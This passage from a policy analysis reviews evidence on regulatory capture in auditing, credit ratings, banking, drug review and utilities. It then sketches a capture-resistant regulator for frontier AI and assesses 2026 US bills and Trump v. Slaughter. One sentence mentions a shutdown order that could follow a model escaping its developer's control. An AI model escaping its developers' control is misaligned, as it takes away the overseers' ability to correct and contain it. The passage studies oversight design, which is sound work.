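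Timing also affects how long a reform lasts. Carrigan found that newspaper coverage of offshore oil rose tenfold between March and May 2010, then fell almost to its usual level by August. By March 2011, polls showed more support for prioritising economic growth over the environment than before the spill. Officials did not finish splitting MMS until October 2011, after most of the public pressure had gone. Companies and politicians who wanted more drilling still had reason to pay attention.

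### The regulators that nobody investigates

These cases were easy to find because something went badly wrong. Three of the four reforms followed disasters, and Birhane and colleagues point out that protective rules in other fields have often followed tragedies too. After a disaster, inquiries look for weaknesses in the regulator, but nobody holds a similar inquiry into a regulator with the same weaknesses whose industry had no accident.

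Studying only regulators that failed makes it hard to tell which weaknesses cause failure. Suppose 80 of 100 regulators have a second duty that conflicts with safety, and this duty has no effect on whether they fail. A researcher who picked four failed regulators would still find the conflicting duty in all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). To test whether the duty matters, the researcher would also need to compare how often regulators with and without it succeed.

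Successes are harder to find than failures, because a reviewer who stops a harmful product before anyone uses it may leave no evidence except the company's complaints. Kelsey became famous because thalidomide harmed thousands of children in countries that sold it, which showed what she had prevented in the United States. If every country had refused the drug, nobody would have known how much harm it could do, and Merrell could have described her as a bureaucrat who delayed a useful medicine.

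## Safeguards that have been tested in other industries

A few studies compare similar factories, bonds, banks or drugs under different arrangements, such as who pays the inspector or how long a reviewer has to decide. These comparisons are better evidence of which safeguards work than the history of a failed regulator, because nobody knows how the same agency would have behaved under different rules.

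### Who chooses and pays the inspector

Many industries rely on private inspectors hired by the companies they inspect, which gives inspectors who want more work a reason to write favourable reports. The Indian state of Gujarat has used this system to police factory pollution since 1996. Its safeguards included certifying auditors, limiting each team to 15 plants a year and barring audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. The state could also decertify anyone who filed a false report. Yet plants could reportedly buy an audit for $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors probably never took them.

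Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. They studied 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half, they made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee that covered the cost of the measurements.
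3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some of these plants, without having warned the auditors that this could happen. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

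Under the old system, about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Auditors often chose a number just below the limit, which made the plant look legal without making it look suspiciously clean. The pattern was clear for particles in smoke:

| System | Auditors' readings at 75–100% of the limit | Colleges' readings at 75–100% of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plant hires the auditor | 73% | 19% |
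| Random assignment, central pay and rechecks | 39% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on attracting more honest firms.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network all four researchers belong to, puts the reduction at 28%. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

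The way the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate reports therefore gave the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up, but plants slightly over the limit had little to fear.

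The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on reporting. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the effect, and capping the highest readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The experiment also can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. But Duflo and colleagues expect the changes to work best together. An auditor assigned at random could still take a bribe if nobody rechecked the readings, and an auditor hired by the plant would still profit from a reputation for leniency.

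All the plants were small or medium-sized, each with less than about $2 million invested. The most accurate auditors earned roughly $350 more per audit than the least accurate, a bonus that a large company could easily outbid. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the colleges might eventually collude with auditors.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the auditor nor the regulator has any say. India's national government included random assignment in new audit rules ten years later. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an analysis by two law students, points out that a government officer's report overrides the auditor's when they conflict, and that nobody has to publish the audits. A company that can't choose its auditor might try to influence the officer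 instead, although overriding an audit requires written reasons and a senior official's approval.

### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit-rating agencies deal with much larger companies than Gujarat's auditors do. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and a better grade lets the borrower pay less interest. Investors once paid for these ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

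*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. An improving economy can't explain why S&P's ratings caught up, because both agencies were rating the same bonds.

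S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut interest rates by about 0.1 percentage points, saving an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only where it had more to gain, for instance when the issuer was likely to pay a large fee, or where the issuer had a greater need for a better grade.

Some of the higher ratings may have been deserved. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switches and found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults once issuers paid them. A company may share more private information with an agency it has hired.

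Evidence from India favours the less generous explanation. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* studied rating agencies that also sold other services to the companies they rated. These agencies rated such clients 0.3 notches (steps on the rating scale) higher than other agencies did. The clients then defaulted more often than other companies with the same rating, which should not have happened if the agencies had simply known more about them. Both findings may be right, because a fee for the rating itself could improve the flow of information while fees for other services buy higher ratings.

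Charging investors for credit ratings doesn't solve the problem either. Investors may want generous ratings for bonds they already own, or for riskier bonds with higher returns that they couldn't otherwise buy. *Conflicts of interest in subscriber-paid credit ratings* found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, gave more optimistic and less accurate ratings to companies that more of its clients had invested in. In *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou compared Egan-Jones with three agencies that issuers pay, including S&P and Fitch. Egan-Jones's ratings were less strict and less accurate than S&P's but stricter than Fitch's, so neither way of paying was clearly better.

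Gujarat's reform changed who paid auditors and also stopped their income from depending on pleasing anyone who wanted a particular result. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress considered something similar for ratings of complex investments such as bundles of mortgages. Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* explains that the law told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study a system in which an independent body would assign rating agencies to these investments. The SEC had to adopt that system unless it decided that an alternative would serve the public better.

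In December 2012 the SEC recommended holding a roundtable as the next step, according to the law firm Orrick. The SEC never introduced the assignment system. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every audit market they knew of, the inspected company hired its own auditor. Random assignment has strong evidence from small factories but almost no record with large companies.

### Which government employs the examiner

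*Inconsistent Regulators* studied state-chartered banks that state and federal examiners take turns inspecting. Federal examiners lowered safety ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who raised ratings more often and so undid some of the downgrades. Under federal examiners, banks reported worse loans and lower profits, but more capital to absorb losses.

Agarwal and colleagues found that state leniency was associated with more bank failures and with banks repaying less of the government aid they had received. This suggests that at least some of the federal downgrades were justified, although a strict examiner can also punish sound banks. This evidence is weaker than the comparison within each bank because places with lenient examiners may also have had weaker economies.

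In a 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that industry capture could explain some of the differences in leniency between states. The published version instead emphasises limited resources and concern for the local economy. The bank benefits from the leniency whatever the examiner's motive.

State regulators disputed the draft. Their professional association, CSBS (2012), sent the researchers comments that March. One of its officials also told reporters that the study was biased because two of the four researchers worked for Federal Reserve banks. The concern was reasonable, since the Federal Reserve is one of the federal supervisors in the comparison. But the researchers' affiliation doesn't account for the results, because the law sets the rotation and the researchers didn't control which examiner visited a bank.

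The study shows that an examiner's employer matters, but it doesn't test whether alternating examiners works better than relying on one. A second examiner may catch what the first missed, but may also reverse a justified downgrade. To measure the benefit of alternating, researchers would need to compare these banks with similar ones that only one government inspected. The study also provides little evidence about the richest banks, because most of the largest American banks have federal charters and state examiners don't take turns supervising them.

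### What drug companies' fees paid for

In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies for reviewing new drugs. In return, the FDA accepted targets for how quickly it would decide. In 1997 Congress shortened the target for ordinary drugs to ten months and kept the target for priority drugs at six. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

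Industry fees paid for more FDA reviewers. In a 2003 article in *Health Affairs*, Daniel Carpenter and three colleagues found that review times depended on how many staff the FDA had, not on whether companies or Congress paid for them. If they are right, Congress could have sped up reviews by funding more staff itself, without making the FDA depend on industry money.

Critics of the law had warned about that dependence, as Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) recounts. The FDA is in a stronger position than the Office of Thrift Supervision was, because a drug company can't take its application to a more lenient American regulator. Drug companies also owe the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so they can't use it to buy a particular approval. But the fee programme expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates new targets with industry before Congress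 renews it, which lets companies bargain over how the agency works.

The deadlines may have harmed some patients. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the approval times of new drugs since 1950. After the deadlines were introduced, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were about 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high.

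These estimates are imprecise because companies withdraw very few drugs. The true figure for withdrawals could plausibly have been from 1.3 to 28 times as high as in the comparison group. Difficult drugs also take longer to review, so some of the drugs approved near the deadline may have been riskier already. This can't easily explain the whole pattern, because the safer comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which had taken even longer to review.

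The FDA rejected the findings. Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the agency was preparing a rebuttal when the study came out. FDA staff later argued that the researchers had put some drugs in the wrong group and that the link between approval just before a deadline and later safety problems was not statistically significant in the agency's own data. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected errors but stood by their main conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter and a different group of colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

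Even if the deadlines did cause harm, faster reviews also got useful drugs to patients sooner. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the fee law had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, compared with at most 56,000 lost to drugs that companies later withdrew. The loss estimate excludes harm from drugs that stayed on the market. Still, if the benefits were close to that large, the law served the public as well as the companies and wouldn't count as capture. Carpenter's 2008 team, quoted in Psychiatric Times, argued that more staff and less reliance on deadlines could keep reviews equally fast without the added risk.

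### Paying someone to oppose the company

When a state commission sets electricity prices, the power company can send lawyers, accountants and engineers to the hearing. A household that might save $20 a year has no reason to hire a lawyer. Many American states have therefore created consumer advocates, public offices that argue for customers before the commission. The advocate can question the company's figures and propose its own, but the commission still sets the prices.

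Early evidence came from interviews and surveys. In *The Politics of Public Utility Regulation* (1983), the political scientist William Gormley studied 12 states and found that official advocates were most effective on technical questions, such as how to calculate a fair profit, while volunteer groups did better on simpler issues that the public could follow. The first finding is encouraging because companies usually face the least opposition on technical decisions. But the study relied heavily on participants' opinions about who had influence.

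Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller (2014) found in *The Impact of Consumer Advocates on Regulatory Policy in the Electric Utility Sector* that state utility commissions allowed electricity companies lower returns for their shareholders in states with a consumer advocate. If shareholders have $10 billion invested in a company, cutting the permitted return by even 0.1 percentage points saves customers about $10 million a year, before any effect on taxes.

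Advocates also negotiate with companies directly. In the Florida cases from 1976 to 2002 that the economist Stephen Littlechild studied, settlements with the state's advocate accounted for most of the value of price cuts. Companies often got more flexible accounting rules in return. Nobody knows what the commission would have ordered without a settlement, so some of those cuts might have happened anyway.

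The comparison between states has a similar weakness. Politicians who side with consumers may both create an advocate and appoint tougher commissioners, in which case the advocate would get credit for the commissioners' decisions. Profits can also fall so low that a company can't pay for maintenance, and an advocate who concentrates on this year's bills might not object to the neglect until it causes outages.

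Power companies are at least a demanding test, since many are large and have a local monopoly. But an advocate for electricity customers has an unusually clear aim, because nearly all customers want lower bills. An advocate for public safety would have to decide how much risk people should accept, and different groups would disagree about that.

### How strong the evidence is

The ranking below gives most weight to studies that rule out other explanations, so a safeguard near the bottom may still work well. Cooling-off periods fall in the middle because they reduce moves into lobbying but have mixed effects on policy. Splitting an agency comes last because the evidence is individual histories without a comparison group.

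The two best-supported findings come mainly from studies of small firms. Large companies appear only in the weaker studies, and no study tested a safeguard against a few companies worth a trillion dollars each.

| Rank | Safeguard | Best comparison | Main finding | Firms tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random assignment, central pay and rechecks together | Randomised experiment | False reports fell by about 80% | Small and medium-sized factories |
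| 2 | Supervisors less tied to the local economy | State and federal examiners at the same banks | Federal examiners downgraded almost twice as often | Mostly smaller banks |
| 3 | Stopping inspected companies from paying for their own ratings | Two agencies rating the same bonds | Ratings rose when issuers paid, but may have become more accurate | Companies large enough to issue bonds |
| 4 | Avoiding rigid deadlines | Drugs approved just before deadlines and at other times | More safety problems near deadlines, though the FDA disagrees | Drug companies, many of them large |
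| 5 | Publicly funded consumer advocates | States with and without an advocate | Lower permitted profits, perhaps partly because of state politics | Regional monopolies |
| 6 | Industry fees to pay for reviewers | Review times before and after the fees | Faster reviews, but public money might have done the same | Drug companies, many of them large |

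## What a capture-resistant frontier AI regulator would need

No country has yet combined the safeguards that worked in other industries into a regulator for frontier AI. We can see how they might fit together by following a single model from its first notification to the investigation of an accident, checking each stage for ways a very rich developer could escape oversight. The developer is the one from the licensing example, which has annual revenue of $50 billion and loses $200 million for each week of delay.

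### Notification and funding

The developer first has to tell the regulator that the model exists. A law could require this whenever training uses more than a set amount of computing power, but *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that such triggers go out of date and are easy to game. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, beat many larger models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used too little computing power to fall under California's SB 1047. Legislators would also have to decide whether to count the computing power used for failed training runs or for producing training data, and a developer could use any ambiguity to stay just below the threshold.

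Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead, once its yearly spending on AI research or computing power passed a certain amount. A developer might move spending to a subsidiary to stay below that amount, so the law would have to count affiliates' spending too. The rule would also cover harmless projects at large companies and miss a small company that finds a cheap way to build something dangerous.

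The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines the two approaches. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and gives them more duties as they grow.

| Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Any | Report on new models and serious incidents |
| Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework and hire a yearly auditor |
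| Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

Roughly five companies would fall in the top group, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The Commerce Department could raise any of these thresholds by regulation, but only Congress could lower them. Developers would therefore have a reason to keep lobbying the department for increases, while anyone who wanted a lower threshold would need a new law. A more balanced bill would let the department move thresholds in both directions and require it to publish its reasons.

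Notification is also a good time to collect the regulator's funding. A levy fixed by statute would protect the regulator from political budget cuts. The regulator also wouldn't have to fear losing fee-paying companies, as the Office of Thrift Supervision did, because every large developer would owe the levy whatever the regulator decided. Congress can fund an agency outside the annual budget, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2024.

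The law should set the levy's total and divide it among developers. If the levy were a percentage of AI spending, the regulator's income would grow with the industry, which would give it a reason to favour growth. A levy of $300 million a year shared equally by five developers would cost each $60 million, or 0.12% of the example company's revenue. The total would be 20 times what the American testing centre now receives. Developers could still lobby Congress to cut it, but they would have to do so openly. The FRONTIER Act's only fee covers the cost of registering developers.

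### Testing

A public body would then choose an evaluator at random from an approved list and pay it from the levy. A second team would repeat some of the tests without warning, as in the Gujarat experiment. The developer would have to provide a version of the model without safeguards.

A developer that can't choose its evaluator can try to win favor with every evaluator on the list by offering research contracts, free computing power or the prospect of jobs. If six of ten listed evaluators have other contracts with the developer, there is a one in three chance that the first and second teams both do (6/10 × 5/9). The regulator could exclude any evaluator that has taken the developer's money in the past three years, but that would leave only four, and they might be busy or lack the right skills.

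The developer could also make a long test superficial by restricting what evaluators see. To expose this, Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, suggests discounting each evaluator's hours for limited independence and access:

credited hours = h × ι × α

Here h is the number of hours worked, ι measures the evaluator's independence and α measures access, both on a scale up to 1. As an illustration, Mehta sets α at 1 when evaluators can examine the model's inner workings and at 0.2 when they can only send it questions. A fully independent team that spent 1,000 hours sending questions would therefore get credit for 200 hours. A developer could still inflate the total with hours of easy testing, so Mehta would also discount work that repeats what others have done.

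### Permission

The body that decides whether a model can go on sale should be separate from the one that tests it. If the evaluators then found a fault that would take six weeks and cost the developer $1.2 billion to fix, they would have no earlier approval to defend, and the developer would have to win over two organisations. The deciding body would apply a published standard and explain in writing whenever it was stricter or more lenient than the testers advised.

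The FRONTIER Act requires the government to give reasons mainly for strict decisions. A verifier that finds an imminent risk of catastrophe must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. A final order suspending the model must include written findings, but the secretary can also do nothing without having to explain why. A developer that persuaded the secretary to ignore a warning would therefore leave little evidence of capture.

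A public advocate could make capture harder. Like the advocates who oppose electricity companies, it would have its own budget, engineers and access to confidential evidence. People disagree about how much risk to accept, so its job should be limited to arguing that the evidence doesn't meet the published standard, and the deciding body would have to answer those arguments.

The developer might overwhelm the advocate with documents or hire away its best engineers. Hearings also take time, and two extra weeks would cost the developer $400 million. A deadline would limit the delay, but drug reviews suggest that rigid deadlines can lead to worse decisions. The regulator could be allowed to pause the deadline if it gives a technical reason.

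### Publication

Testers would not have to worry that a harsh finding will lose them the developer's cooperation if they had a legal duty to publish and the power to demand access. The law could require them to release their findings within 30 days of the decision, even if the developer objects.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier sends its full report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften it first. But the developer publishes the public version and can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general can ask the Commerce Department to review a redaction, but journalists and researchers can't, and the bill exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests. A developer could label an embarrassing finding a trade secret, and the finding could stay hidden if no official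 challenged the redaction.

An independent reviewer could handle these claims and hear challenges from outsiders. It would need staff with both technical knowledge and security clearance. If they released the wrong detail, criminals might use it.

### Investigation

Suppose criminals later use the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The regulator that approved the model would have a reason to call the attack unforeseeable, so a separate organisation should investigate both the developer and the regulator, as the National Transportation Safety Board does after air crashes. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the other main House bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would create such an organisation. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report most serious incidents within 72 hours, while the AI Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days.

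Investigators also need employees who will tell them what the company knew. An engineer who is due to receive $5 million in shares may stay silent even if the law forbids the company from firing her. Rewards might help, but American financial whistleblowers receive at most 30% of the penalties collected, and 30% of the FRONTIER Act's maximum fine of $1 million for one day's violation would be $300,000. Protection would therefore have to cover the shares she stood to lose.

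The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section, though it would let members of the public report incidents confidentially. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the draft it grew out of, included whistleblower protections. Even strong protections have limits, because a company can tell fewer employees about a problem. Some reports will also be mistaken or malicious, and investigators will spend time ruling them out.

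### Who pays the verifier and who can dismiss it

Several proposals would give much of this work to private organisations. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government authorise competing private bodies to certify developers that opt in. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, proposed a similar system in which the state attorney general would approve the certifying bodies.

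Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed a compulsory version called regulatory markets. As Mehta summarises it, government sets the outcomes it wants, licensed private regulators compete to oversee developers, and government audits those regulators.

| Proposal | Who pays the verifier | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|
| Entity-based rules (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | Left open | Left open |
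| Private certification (Ball) and SB 813 | Probably the developer | The developer, by switching or opting out; government, by withdrawing approval |
| Regulatory markets | The developer | The developer, by switching; government, by withdrawing the licence |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably the developer, which hires it | The developer, apparently; the Commerce Department, by revoking its licence |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Taxpayers, because Homeland Security does the checking | The president, through the department |

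There are serious arguments for private verifiers, which can pay more than government and change their methods faster. Ball also thinks nobody yet knows the best way to govern frontier AI, so several bodies should try different approaches. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law.

But if developers choose the verifier, competition can reward leniency. A verifier that worked for all of the roughly five developers would lose about a fifth of its income if one left, a larger share than Washington Mutual supplied of the Office of Thrift Supervision's revenue. Ball's framework includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and under the FRONTIER Act a verifier must show that it is independent of the industry. Congress's auditors would also report each year on threats to that independence.

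The FRONTIER Act forbids a developer to make its yearly auditor's pay depend on the audit's results, but it contains no such rule for the more powerful verifier. Instead, it tells the Commerce Department to write conflict-of-interest regulations, which developers could lobby to weaken. The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits unless they caused death or serious injury through wilful misconduct. That protection might attract more firms to the work, but a careless verifier would risk only its licence.

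Congress could keep verifiers competing for work but have a public body assign them, instead of letting developers choose. The public body would give more work to the verifiers that found the most real faults. It could measure this by hiding known faults in test versions of a model and counting how many each verifier found. However, developers would have to help create those versions, and the public body would need enough expertise to judge the results.

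Industry might resist even the current text. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported complaints about the "aggressive auditing regime" in the earlier draft.

The AI Kill Switch Act avoids the problem of private payment because government staff would check that a developer had obeyed a shutdown order. But the department could issue an order only after an incident, such as a model escaping its developer's control or causing at least ten deaths. The maximum fine for disobeying, $20 million a day, is also less than the $28.6 million a day that the example developer would lose by withdrawing its model. The FRONTIER Act's fine is half as large, but even a billionaire would probably take seriously its penalty of up to ten years in prison for wilfully breaking an emergency order.

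Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless it passes them first.

### What American law allows

Congress used to protect some regulators from political control by forbidding the president to fire their leaders without a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The U.S. Supreme Court removed much of that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), in March 2025. The court sided with him 6–3 and overruled a 1935 precedent.

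Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Trump v. Slaughter* explains that the court classed the FTC's work of making rules, judging cases and suing companies as executive power, so the president must be able to fire the people who do it. An AI licensing body would need some of the same powers. The ruling concerned only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service considers similar protections against firing at dozens of other agencies precarious. On the same day, the court upheld such protection for the Federal Reserve's governors, an exception that a new AI regulator probably couldn't claim.

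Scholars disagree about how much *Trump v. Slaughter* will change. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Legal and Practical Independence after Slaughter and Cook* argues that most independent agencies had long been political. MacCarthy (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*, also expects only a small increase in presidential power. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried that it gives the president the agencies' vast powers to make rules and judge cases, according to The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026). Presidential control could make influence simpler for a rich developer, which would need to persuade one president instead of a majority of a bipartisan commission.

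The FTC is already following the president's AI policy. Lawfare reports that the agency has claimed its founding law could override some state AI laws, while admitting that the law contains no explicit preemption clause.

Another Lawfare article concludes that supporters of AI regulation must now choose between an agency under presidential control and a system of private regulators. A president can't fire a private verifier but could still exert indirect pressure, because under the FRONTIER Act the commerce secretary, whom the president can fire, would appoint the official who licenses verifiers. Government testers may not be safe either. Law professor Gillian Metzger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling's broad language might give presidents more power over ordinary civil servants, although other precedents protect them.

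Transformer's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* sees the ruling as an opportunity to stop relying on independence that never really existed. The argument has some merit, because the head of a regulator must still obey the law even if the president can fire her. Congress can write the levy, publication dates and random assignment of evaluators into statute, which leaves fewer decisions for a president or a company to influence. States also have more freedom, since the ruling concerns the federal Constitution's division of power. California could give the head of its own AI regulator a fixed term.

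The FRONTIER Act would limit that option by overriding state rules on audits and incident reports for frontier developers. The earlier draft's override would have lasted three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the FRONTIER Act's narrower one has no end date. In return, state attorneys general, whom the president can't fire, could do part of the advocate's job by receiving reports and suing developers. But if the federal attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to stop, so a federal official who wanted to help a developer could bring a weak case and settle it cheaply.

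Courts are another check on a regulator, but they protect developers better than the public. A company can challenge a strict rule, and since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. But someone who thinks the agency is too lenient must show that its decision harmed her personally, and courts usually refuse to review an agency's choice not to enforce a law. A precise statute helps with both problems because it gives companies fewer unclear words to dispute and makes a missed duty easier to prove.

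Fast government action can leave developers with little protection too. Under the FRONTIER Act, a temporary emergency order could last up to 45 days, during which courts could hear only constitutional objections. The developer could ask the Commerce Department for a hearing, but 45 days off the market would cost the example company about $1.3 billion. The bill would also bar the government from using any other law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would make it harder to send another secret export-control letter like the one Anthropic received in June, though officials could try to avoid the ban by giving a different reason.

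The Center for American Progress suggests letting Congress override decisions to restrict models. A simple vote of Congress probably wouldn't be enough, because the Supreme Court rejected that method in 1983. Congress would have to pass a new law, which the president could veto.

### Scarce experts, computing power and rival governments

Separate bodies for testing, permission and investigation would all compete for the same few experts. They could borrow staff from developers and keep them away from their own employer's models. Mehta proposes this for groups that respond to AI dangers, which would also include government and university experts. This would ease the shortage, but a borrowed engineer may still be lenient with a company she hopes to join, and rivals could learn each other's secrets.

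A regulator may be able to afford enough computing power to run many of its tests on its own machines. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train, but only a small cluster to run. If the regulator used the developer's computers instead, the company could watch the tests and fix only the faults they were about to expose. The main drawback is the security risk, since a copy of the model would have to leave the company, and anyone who stole it from the regulator would get a product worth billions of dollars.

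Rapid progress will also make any list of tests outdated. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The regulator must be able to change its tests quickly, but flexible rules are easier to weaken without anyone noticing. It could publish every change with the reasons for it, and let the advocate object afterwards so that urgent changes don't have to wait.

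Developers can also play governments against each other by threatening to move. A law is harder to escape if it applies to every company that sells in a market, wherever the company is based. Even a developer willing to give up a state's tax breaks would hardly give up all its American customers. This works less well for models that a company uses only internally, because the company could run them abroad.

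Bank regulators have a partial answer to the same problem. An international committee in Basel sets common standards, and each country enforces them on its own banks. Mehta would apply this model to AI, with bodies such as the EU AI Office and the British institute sharing a format for reports. Common minimum standards would give developers less reason to move, but governments that want investment could still enforce them weakly.

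### Whether to tackle the wealth itself

All these safeguards depend on statutes, and a company with enough political influence can get a statute changed. Some critics therefore want to reduce the influence of wealth directly.

Campaign Legal Center wants voters to be able to trace campaign donations to their original source, and it wants stronger rules to keep super PACs separate from the candidates they support. It regards these as partial measures and ultimately wants to overturn the legal framework that *Citizens United* created. Congress can't cap independent spending unless the Supreme Court changes its position or the country amends the Constitution. Public funding of campaigns is legal, but in 2011 the court struck down an Arizona program that gave candidates extra funds when opponents or outside groups spent heavily against them.

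Defenders of the present system reply that spending limits restrict political speech, and a cap would silence people who want stricter AI rules as well as those who oppose them. The 2026 results and the European studies of unequal influence also give reason to doubt that a cap would achieve much, though it might reduce legislators' fear of a well-funded attack.

Competition policy would instead reduce companies' incentive to capture the regulator, because Olson's free-rider problem grows as more companies share the market. But breaking up developers could lead more companies to race to release models first, and the regulator would need more evaluators to keep up with them. A narrower policy would stop large technology companies from owning stakes in rival developers. Google would then have more reason to expose a fault in Anthropic's models, though Anthropic would have to find other investors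 to pay for its computing power.

A tax on very large fortunes would be slower. Suppose a founder with $20 billion paid 2% of her fortune every year and the rest didn't grow. After ten years she would still have about $16.3 billion, enough for 163 political campaigns at $100 million each. The tax might also make her sell shares, which would reduce her financial stake in AI rules but give her more cash to spend on politics. The tax wouldn't apply to money held by companies, and a federal version would face a constitutional challenge because the Constitution requires Congress to divide "direct" taxes among the states by population.

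Supporters can answer that a tax could be useful without making anyone poor, since the revenue could pay for public evaluators and advocates. The harder objection is that Congress would have to pass any of these measures while the wealthy lobbied against them. A levy on developers would face the same problem, but it would threaten only a few companies, whereas a wealth tax would unite rich people from every industry against it.

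Barnett gives some reason not to wait for the larger reforms. He classifies AI companies' political influence as reversible, but society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. If he is right, a regulator will find it harder to withdraw a dangerous model once hospitals, banks and government offices can't work without it, even if its developer has lost all its influence in Washington.
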